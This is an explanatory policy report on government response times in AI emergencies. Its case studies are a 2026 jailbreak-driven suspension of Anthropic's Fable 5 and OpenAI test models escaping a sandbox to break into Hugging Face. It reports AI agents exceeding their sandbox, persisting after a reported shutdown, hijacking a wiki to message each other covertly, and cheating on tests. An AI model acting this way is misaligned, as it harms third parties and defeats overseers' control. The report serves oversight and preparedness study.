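# How fast can governments mobilize technical capacity in an AI safety emergency?

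## What is an AI safety emergency, and what would a government have to do in one?

An AI safety emergency is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes or threatens serious harm and a government has to act within hours to weeks. The definition includes threatened harm because, in some of the worst cases, little can be done once the harm has occurred. Planners for terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics have long prepared for dangers whose form and date they cannot know, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to AI. The definition excludes slow harms, which *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls "standing conditions". One of its examples is the roughly 500,000 people a week who, by OpenAI's count, use ChatGPT while showing risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This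 may be as serious as any emergency, but it has no onset from which to time a response.

A government's response time runs from the start of an incident to the government's first effective action. To shorten it, a government has to mobilize, which means putting people, money, equipment and legal powers to work on a task faster than normal procedure allows. Few governments have planned this for AI. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). As of February 2026, no other country had a national plan for an AI crisis, according to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026); Australia planned to handle AI incidents within its general crisis framework. The AI incidents of June and July 2026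 came less than six months later.

### Models, weights and compute

The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models, which can write prose and code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older software did one fixed job. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers make a model. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. In training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

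Compute means those chips and the data centres and software around them. A developer needs compute to train a model and, in smaller amounts, each time someone uses it. The weights are a file that holds the result of training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, in some cases for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. A government dealing with a dangerous model therefore needs to know where the copies are and which chips could run them.

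### The kinds of emergency

Loss of control is the least familiar kind. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, uses a broader definition that covers situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. If an AI program broke out of a test environment on Monday and reached other companies' machines before its developer shut it down on Tuesday, that would arguably be a loss of control under RAND's definition. It almost certainly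 wouldn't meet the stricter one, so an agency using that definition might never start to respond. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when such an incident should set off an emergency response.

The theft of model weights can cause an emergency even if the model itself does not misbehave. Wasil and colleagues imagine a developer that has paused work on a powerful model because its safeguards are not ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and runs the model without the safeguards. Nobody can "unrelease" weights, as they put it, so a government has few options after the theft, and Wasil and colleagues would put most of the effort into prevention. A government is in much the same position if a developer publishes its weights and learns months later that users can strip out the protections.

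In an AI-assisted attack, a model makes human attackers more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also cite companies' security analyses of malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. Governments already have institutions for epidemics and cyberattacks, so this should be the easiest kind of AI emergency to respond to at short notice.

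*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adds power concentration to the list. Wasil and colleagues give the example of an AI company's leadership using its own system to overpower the government. A response plan that assumes a functioning government would be of little use in that case.

In most of these cases, waiting for confirmed harm wastes the time in which action would help most. Gomez and colleagues name three events that should trigger escalation before anyone confirms harm: a model gives assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone takes a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a system. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that any case of smallpox requires notification. The reporting laws that took effect in 2026 mostly require harm first. California's SB 53, which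 has applied to frontier developers since January, treats a theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act, whose incident-reporting duty has applied since 2 August, also generally requires harm. Gomez and colleagues found only one clear exception, a clause in SB 53 on models that use deceptive techniques against their developer to subvert controls. On that reading, a developer can know for days that its weights have been stolen and have no duty under either provision to tell anyone.

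### Evaluating, containing, and finding the means to do both

Mengesha and colleagues use a test case in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. The case raises the questions of who would notice, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal power would let it reach the cloud company or order a shutdown. One can answer these questions, or find that one cannot, without taking a view on how likely the event is.

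Once an agency has settled all that, it still has to evaluate the model to learn what it can do and how it behaves, including whether it can find unknown flaws in software and whether it resists shutdown. In the United States, this testing is the job of CAISSI, a Commerce Department unit called CAISI until autumn 2026 and the US AI Safety Institute before that. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. Testers need access to the model, ideally without its safeguards, because testing a model that refuses dangerous requests shows little about what it could do for someone who had removed the refusals. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A quick evaluation can therefore produce a reassuring but meaningless result.

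Containment means stopping a system from acting or spreading by cutting access to it, shutting it down or securing its copies. Gruetzemacher's containment measures target what an AI system needs to keep running, including data centres, networks and electric power. They range from isolating particular machines to shutting down power and industrial production, with catastrophic side effects. Containment alone does not eliminate the threat, because a system that has left dormant copies on scattered devices can start again when the restrictions lift.

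Evaluation and containment conflict when time is short. An agency that finishes its tests before it acts gives the system time to spread. If it acts first, it may shut down something harmless at great expense. Wasil and colleagues favour acting first. If there are warning signs that AI-driven research is producing runaway gains in capability, they would have the government halt the system's development, secure the weights and convene AI and national security experts, all within 48 hours. That seems right for a model that is still in one company's data centre, where a pause delays the company's work by some days, but the decision is much harder for a model that hospitals and banks already use.

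Testing and containment draw on the same scarce people and equipment. Testing takes specialists and the chips to run the model. Containment takes people who understand cloud systems, and perhaps computing power too, since Gruetzemacher's measures include deploying other AI systems against the one being contained. A government that doesn't keep enough people or equipment available depends on surge capacity, meaning extra staff or hardware it can call in at short notice.

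Mengesha and colleagues rated whether a government could use each capability in time, in each crisis scenario, without specific preparation. For 12 of the 13 capabilities, the answer was mostly no. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. Biological and cyber crises fared better because existing institutions could absorb part of the work. Under most of the decision rules the team tried, the top priorities were mobilizing institutions and joint international action. Under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, against 32 per cent for containing a model's deployment. The ratings are the team's own judgements, with at most two per item, and cover 13 of the 65 capabilities they had listed. They say they hold the rankings lightly. The percentages are close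 to worthless as measurements, but the broad pattern is more believable because it follows from what the tasks require.

### How response time adds up

Response time has five stages. Detection lasts until someone, often the developer, notices that something is wrong. Reporting lasts until the government is told. Decision lasts until an official with the authority to act chooses to do so, which includes checking that the alarm is real. In the fourth stage, the government secures the prerequisites for acting: legal authority, people, access to the system, and compute. The last stage is the action itself, which lasts until it takes effect.

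Detection, reporting, decision and action happen one after another, so their durations add. The prerequisites can run side by side, and then they cost only as much as the slowest of them:

*response time = detection + reporting + decision + max(authority, people, access, compute) + action*

The figures in this example are invented. Hiring takes 90 days in one version and 7 in the other, and everything else stays the same.

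| Stage | Days, slow hiring | Days, fast hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 3 |
| Reporting | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 |
| Prerequisites: authority | 1 | 1 |
| Prerequisites: people | **90** | 7 |
| Prerequisites: access | 10 | **10** |
| Prerequisites: compute | 5 | 5 |
| Action | 7 | 7 |
| **Response time** | **103** | **23** |

When hiring is slow, the total is still 103 days even with free compute and instant access. Cutting hiring to a week saves 80 days. Hiring any faster saves nothing more, because the team would still have to wait for access, and the total would stay at 23 days. Cutting access from 10 days to 5 then brings the total to 20, at which point hiring is the slowest step again. Even with every prerequisite in place beforehand, 13 days remain, and only better detection, faster action by officials or faster work can reduce them.

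The sum assumes that the prerequisites are independent, but sometimes they won't be. If the agency can't demand access until it has legal authority, those two steps take 11 days in sequence, for a total of 24. An agency that did all four in sequence would need 36 days with fast hiring, instead of 23. The sum also treats each item as either finished or unfinished, but a few experts could begin testing before the rest arrive.

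Some emergencies may move faster than any version of this. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. A circuit-breaker moves the decision and the prerequisites in the sum to before the incident. For an AI system that works against its overseers, Gruetzemacher proposes a graduated series of measures that people authorise step by step, so the whole sum still applies.

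### Three kinds of legal tool

Governments can shorten these stages with orders that put government supply first, orders to stop, and waivers of normal procedure. The standard example of a supply order is one made under the US Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950 for the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for purposes as different as missiles and baby formula (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders, which the government marks with a priority rating. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The government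 used the power for COVID-19 vaccine contracts. In the worked sum, it would apply to compute. It does little for hiring, although the Act also provides for a volunteer pool of industry executives whom the government can call into service.

A government might use an order to stop to make a developer halt a training run or withdraw a model, or to make a cloud company cut off a customer. The order shortens the action stage if the recipient controls the relevant copy of the model. A waiver suspends a rule that slows the government itself. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the president normally has to notify congressional committees in writing before guaranteeing loans that total more than $50 million, but can skip the notice in a declared national emergency. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would remove that waiver.

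A legislature can enact any of these in advance as a dormant authority, a power that takes effect only when a defined condition is met. It also has to keep the power from lapsing. Most of the Defense Production Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could issue no new priority-rated contracts until Congress renewed it. Congress later extended the Act to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a further extension in its August draft of a stopgap funding law. The stopgap became law in September and funds agencies until 11 December 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the final text kept the extension on the same terms as the neighbouring provisions, the Act expires again on that date.

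## How fast did governments act in the AI incidents of June and July 2026?

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provide dates for most of these stages. In June, the US government got a frontier model taken off the market within hours of ordering it, then took 18 days to allow it back. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The two companies contained the breach themselves. European regulators had known about it since July but did not formally demand information until the autumn.

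### The June order

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so it was important that Fable 5's safeguards worked.

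Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), wrote on 9 June that the team had built a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, within a few hours of getting access. At first it worked on single questions. After two more days it sometimes worked on harmful tasks with several steps.

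A different jailbreak seems to have prompted the order. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the jailbreak. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined.

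The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately, so the company had no formal notice. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had been warned informally, but at most three days earlier, because the model had been public for only three days. The letter required the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day.

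Accounts of the letter differ. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited possible use of the models by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Both accounts could be accurate if the letter named the feared users but didn't describe the jailbreak. The government didn't publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* could only infer that it rested on export-control law.

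The shutdown cut off users who were not involved in the dispute. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with officials and Amazon. It reran the reported tasks on other models and found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit code, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. CAISSI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

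On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. Alongside the announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to have its technical staff work beside the government's testers. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and it is unclear whether officials made any of it a condition for lifting the order.

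Anthropic objected to the order, arguing that a narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people can use. It said every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so the same standard would halt all new releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Its best evidence is the comparison with other models. If that comparison is right, attackers could still get from other models anything they lost when Fable 5 was switched off. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and CAISSI's favourable verdict is also known through Anthropic.

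The government has said much less. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's explanation at the end, which was that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. There is a reasonable argument for what officials did on 12 June. The head of a very large technology company had told them that a model released that week could help with cyberattacks, and according to Sacks, Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw it. Anthropic then produced a fix in under three weeks, so the request was feasible. On those facts, Wasil and colleagues' rule of acting first would support a short pause.

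The form of the order is harder to defend. It left Americans free to use a model that officials believed anyone could jailbreak, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably have worked through an American account. The order became a full shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't separate its American users from its foreign ones. Just Security's lawyers also noted speculation that the administration was singling the company out, since the Pentagon had already designated it a supply-chain risk in February. Outsiders have neither the order nor the reasoning behind it, so they can't tell whether that is true.

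### The July break-in

On 8 July, OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, through automated monitoring that uses a language model to pick real threats out of routine noise. The date of detection is uncertain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, put it "earlier this week", while Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attack ended on Monday 13 July, so the second account would put detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the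 weekend slowed its response.

The responders then tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. This required pasting in the attacker's commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked those requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours, where the company would normally have expected days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident. A government's response team could meet the same refusals unless it had arranged exemptions with the providers.

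Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it. The dates on OpenAI's side come from its technical report on the incident and its public notice of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, having reported it to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unexpected model behaviour |
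| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report all work on the model family shut down and lock the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more copy from the same family and shuts it down |

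OpenAI and Reuters give different accounts of how the company discovered the escape. OpenAI credits its own alert of 19 July and says that nothing at the time tied it to Hugging Face. According to Paganini (2026), Reuters' sources said OpenAI understood its role only after Hugging Face's post, when staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report had several inaccuracies but didn't list them. In both accounts, OpenAI discovered the escape about eleven days after it happened, when the attack had been over for most of a week.

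The later rows are more worrying. Between 20 and 29 July, OpenAI was trying to shut down its own model on its own computers, with full access and strong reasons to hurry. Its staff reported on 23 July that the model family was shut down, but six days later the company found another copy. An official who relied on the 23 July report would have wrongly believed the shutdown was complete, even though OpenAI had reported in good faith.

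### When governments heard, and what they did

The FBI learned of the breach before OpenAI noticed its agent's activity, according to people familiar with the investigation who spoke to Reuters and are cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement by 16 July. At that point the FBI knew that an unidentified AI system had carried out an intrusion but, as far as is known, had no better idea than Hugging Face which company to contact.

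On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). OpenAI says it was in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no dates. The rest of the early American response came from Congress. Also on 23 July, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported a bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require independent security audits. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking for a briefing.

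At a meeting in early August, the White House showed companies its plan for overseeing the most powerful models. The final version had no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It may have been too late to add one, because the plan had been under negotiation with industry for some time. Still, the meeting took place within weeks of a breach that the public knew about only because two companies chose to describe it.

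Britain's first official response came from the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who spoke of "material national security risks". Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7* noted that neither the National Cyber Security Centre nor the AI Security Institute had published anything on the breach by then, and that the government had abolished its science and technology department ten days earlier. It is unclear when British officials first learned of the incident. The institute did publish related findings that week, reporting that a model it was studying had tried to hack its testing systems and that every frontier model it tested had attempted to cheat, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that on 4 September the chair of a parliamentary committee was still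 asking Narayan which reporting requirements applied to such incidents.

The same institute was much quicker with an incident of its own. On 28 July, AI agents in one of its tests, running on Anthropic and OpenAI models with internet access and some safety filters off, targeted real people and organisations. Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) reported that the institute opened an investigation within an hour of noticing. It already had the staff, the logs and control of the test, all of which it lacked in the OpenAI case.

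The European Commission was probably the first authority to know what had happened. On 31 July, one of its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told it about their incidents before going public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that Claude models got into three outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI discovered its incident on 20 July and published on 21 July, so if the official was right, the Commission heard within about a day of the discovery.

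The Commission had little means of acting on the information. Its power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August, and Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that it was adding 38 people to its AI Office, which would enforce the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over material voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen mentioned the requests publicly on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could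 open formal investigations that month or in January.

### The reporting deadlines

The Commission heard early because OpenAI told it, though probably no law required OpenAI to do so. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that US federal law does not require companies to report incidents involving their internal models. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days from discovery to notify the governor's emergency office of a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline but does not apply until January 2027.

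Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through the July case under both laws and a similar one in Illinois. All three define a critical safety incident in the same words, with four categories. Three require actual harm of a kind the break-in did not cause. The fourth is the clause on deception that Gomez and colleagues singled out, and it has three elements:

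- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think this possible, but the models may simply have used every means available to finish the task.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. They think this arguably true, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill inside a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
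- It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They find this the hardest to satisfy, given limited financial damage and no injuries.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is more definite, reporting that the California law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. I think Arnold and Llerena read the words "designed to elicit this behavior" more accurately, because a test of hacking skill is not a test of whether a model deceives its developer. The practical result is much the same under either reading, because a developer that wants to avoid reporting can dispute each element, and an agency would need the withheld facts to respond.

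Europe's rule is worded more broadly. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But the duty applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never meant to release. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before release. That argument is weaker for the second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a current OpenAI product.

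Suppose all of these rules had applied and the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection:

| Rule | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU code of practice, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
| California | 15 days | 4 August |
| EU code of practice, serious harm | 15 days | 4 August |

OpenAI went public on 21 July, before any of these dates. Stricter deadlines would not have given governments information any sooner here, because those roughly eleven days passed before the deadlines could start running. They would matter more for a company that preferred not to disclose an incident, and mandatory reporting could also require details that a voluntary notice leaves out.

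A second OpenAI incident shows how long that earlier gap can be. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The agents had caused no measurable harm, so neither the five-day nor the 15-day limit clearly applied.

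### Which stages were slow

In June, detection, reporting, decision and action together took no more than three days from the model's release. Amazon found the jailbreak, and reporting it took a telephone call to the Treasury Secretary, which few people who find a jailbreak could make. The government needed almost no time to prepare because it used a power it already had and could send a letter without access to the model, extra experts or compute. Anthropic acted within hours, which was possible because it ran both models as a service and controlled them itself.

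Response time is measured only up to the first effective action, so June counts as a three-day response. That figure leaves out the 18 days that followed, including the testing, which the government put off until after it had acted. For the hospitals that lost access, those 18 days were the main harm. It is uncertain how much of that time went on technical work. Anthropic had to train a classifier and CAISSI had to test it, but the two sides were also negotiating, and the government released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, four days before Fable 5. Faster testing alone might not have shortened the wait by much.

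In July the slowest stage before anyone could act was detection, which took OpenAI about eleven days. Once OpenAI knew, a report reached the Commission in about a day, and the White House adviser was briefed within three. After that, no government made a decision that affected the models. Hugging Face had ended the attack on 13 July, but OpenAI did not halt the main model until 25 July and was still finding copies on the 29th. So for at least a week after officials knew, there was still something for a government to order OpenAI to do.

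The US government had acted on thinner evidence six weeks earlier. Several factors plausibly explain the difference. Fable 5 was on sale to foreigners, so an export order could stop those sales, while the July prototype was for internal use. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration and, according to the White House, had refused a request. OpenAI was cooperating, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to press for the quick release of its next model. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, to review how the models had behaved, so officials could expect an independent account without commissioning one.

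None of those reasons would help if the developer was slow or wrong about its own containment. To check OpenAI's statement of 23 July, a government would have needed its own people to search the company's systems for the copy that OpenAI's staff found six days later.

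## How fast have governments built weapons, ships and energy infrastructure in a crisis?

The best evidence on how quickly a state can create a capacity it lacks comes from wars and one energy crisis. The United States mass-produced cargo ships and built an atomic bomb in the Second World War, and from 2007 it bought thousands of armoured vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan. Germany opened a gas terminal in 2022. All four programmes moved much faster than normal, but the quickest took almost ten months from the start of the crisis to produce its first result.

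### Liberty ships

Britain depended on merchant ships for its supplies, and by the end of 1939, four months into the war, German submarines, mines, aircraft and surface raiders had sunk more than 215 of them, according to *Workhorse of the Fleet* (Bourneuf, 2008). In the autumn of 1940, a British mission came to the United States to order 60 simple cargo ships. Admiral Emory Land, who chaired the US Maritime Commission, the federal agency for merchant shipping, did not want to copy them for the United States. He warned in November that building new shipyards beyond those for the British order would cause waste and lead to "great disappointments" on quick deliveries. President Roosevelt went ahead anyway, and on 3 January 1941 announced a programme of 200 emergency ships, later called Liberty ships.

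In his memos, Land expected the first of the Commission's own standard cargo ships to be delivered after 15 months, followed by 50 a year. He expected the first ship of the British type after 11 months, followed by 100 a year from about the same number of building berths. He put the British type at roughly $1.5 million a ship, compared with $2.25 million or more for the Commission's. The first Liberty ship was ready on 30 December 1941, just under 12 months after Roosevelt's announcement.

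The Commission settled the design in less than four weeks. Its engineers had four days to produce an American alternative, and the shipbuilders who saw it thought it would be easier to build because fewer steel plates needed bending. Admiral Howard Vickery, the vice-chairman, still chose the British hull. Nobody had tested how the new shape would behave at sea, and a firm of naval architects was already redrawing the British plans for American yards. The Commission changed the boilers to a type with interchangeable parts that factories could send to the yards in pieces. It kept an old-fashioned steam engine because there were no turbines to spare. Machine shops across the country could make that engine, as the U.S. Department of Transportation's *SS Patrick Henry* explains, and the design reduced the need for specialised craftsmen.

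Prefabrication did the most to raise output. In a traditional yard, workers assemble the hull piece by piece on the slipway, and no other ship can use the slipway until they launch the hull. In the yards that built Liberty ships, workers welded large sections together elsewhere and cranes lifted them into place, so each ship occupied the slipway for much less time. In the most extreme case, a yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Perry* in November 1942, less than five days after laying the keel. The ship's roughly 250,000 parts reached the slipway as 97 units.

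Bourneuf's monthly figures count the days from laying the keel to delivery:

| Month | Ships completed | Average days to build |
|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 2 | 236 |
| June 1942 | 51 | 122 |
| December 1942 | 82 | 55 |
| December 1943 | 118 | 42 |
| December 1944 | 44 | 49 |

Build time fell from about eight months to six weeks over two years, with more than nine-tenths of the drop in the first year. The average over the whole programme was 62 days.

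Economists long treated these figures as standard evidence of learning by doing, the idea that workers and managers get faster simply by repeating a job. One early analysis found that each doubling of a yard's total output cut the labour needed per ship by 12 to 24 per cent. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) uses the records of Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles. Its first ship took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of work, and its last took 48 days and about 475,000 hours.

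Thompson found that the two spending decisions that founded the yard accounted for only a third of its eventual investment. The rest paid for improvements such as a larger prefabrication plant, more welding equipment and stronger cranes, and for a later conversion to another type of ship. Earlier researchers had measured a yard's equipment by its number of berths, which hardly changed. Because equipment and total output grew together, they attributed to experience much of the productivity gain that came from the new equipment. Crews had also built the first ships while the yard was unfinished, so early productivity was lower than it would have been in a completed yard.

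Quality fell as well. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous. Thompson blames poor supervision and bad welding, which bonuses for fast work encouraged. He found that the more productive a yard was when it built a ship, the more likely that ship was to crack. He also calls the *Robert E. Perry* a publicity stunt. The next fastest ship from the same yard took 25 days to deliver.

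The 1997 draft concludes that these factors leave almost nothing for learning to explain. The published version, Thompson (2001) in the *Journal of Political Economy*, claims only that estimates of learning change when investment data are included, and that yards achieved part of the gain by sacrificing quality. The published claim is safer because the draft's decomposition rests on a single yard. Even so, a government that wanted to repeat the Liberty programme would have to pay for the equipment up front and couldn't rely on practice alone.

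Bourneuf puts the cost at $1.5 million to $2.1 million a ship. Thompson's figures for Calship, drawn from records of the time, are higher, at $3.8 million for the first ship and $2.7 million for the last. Congress knew it was buying a slow vessel, which the Commission's representatives described as a "five-year" ship with doubtful value after the war. But the government sold nearly 1,200 of the 2,710 ships after the war, and some were still carrying cargo in the early 1970s.

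### The Manhattan Project

In October 1939 Roosevelt received a letter signed by Albert Einstein, warning that uranium might be used to make an extremely powerful bomb and hinting that Germany was interested. Roosevelt appointed a committee, but work on an industrial scale began only after the US Army took over in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge that September.

The main obstacle was obtaining the material for a bomb. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. It is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate the two by their tiny difference in mass. The alternative was plutonium, which is made from ordinary uranium in a nuclear reactor. In the autumn of 1942 four separation processes were still in contention. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which reprints the US Energy Department's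 official history, pursuing all four at full scale posed serious problems even for a high-priority project. Groves wanted a decision by the end of the year on which process or processes would produce a bomb soonest.

The Manhattan Project never settled on a single way to make material for a bomb. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes three enrichment methods pursued in parallel at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and an enormous complex built to make plutonium at Hanford, Washington. If each of these four routes had an independent 50 per cent chance of working in time, to use an invented figure, the chance that at least one would work was about 94 per cent (1 − 0.5⁴). The real odds were probably worse, because the routes competed for the same scientists, builders and materials.

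Groves dealt with part of that competition by getting an AAA priority rating from the War Production Board, the agency that allocated industrial supplies. The rating, which appears in the notes on his memoir in bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, put the project's orders ahead of almost everything else the war economy was making. The rating could not create scientific knowledge, so the project also built before it knew as much as a careful engineer would want.

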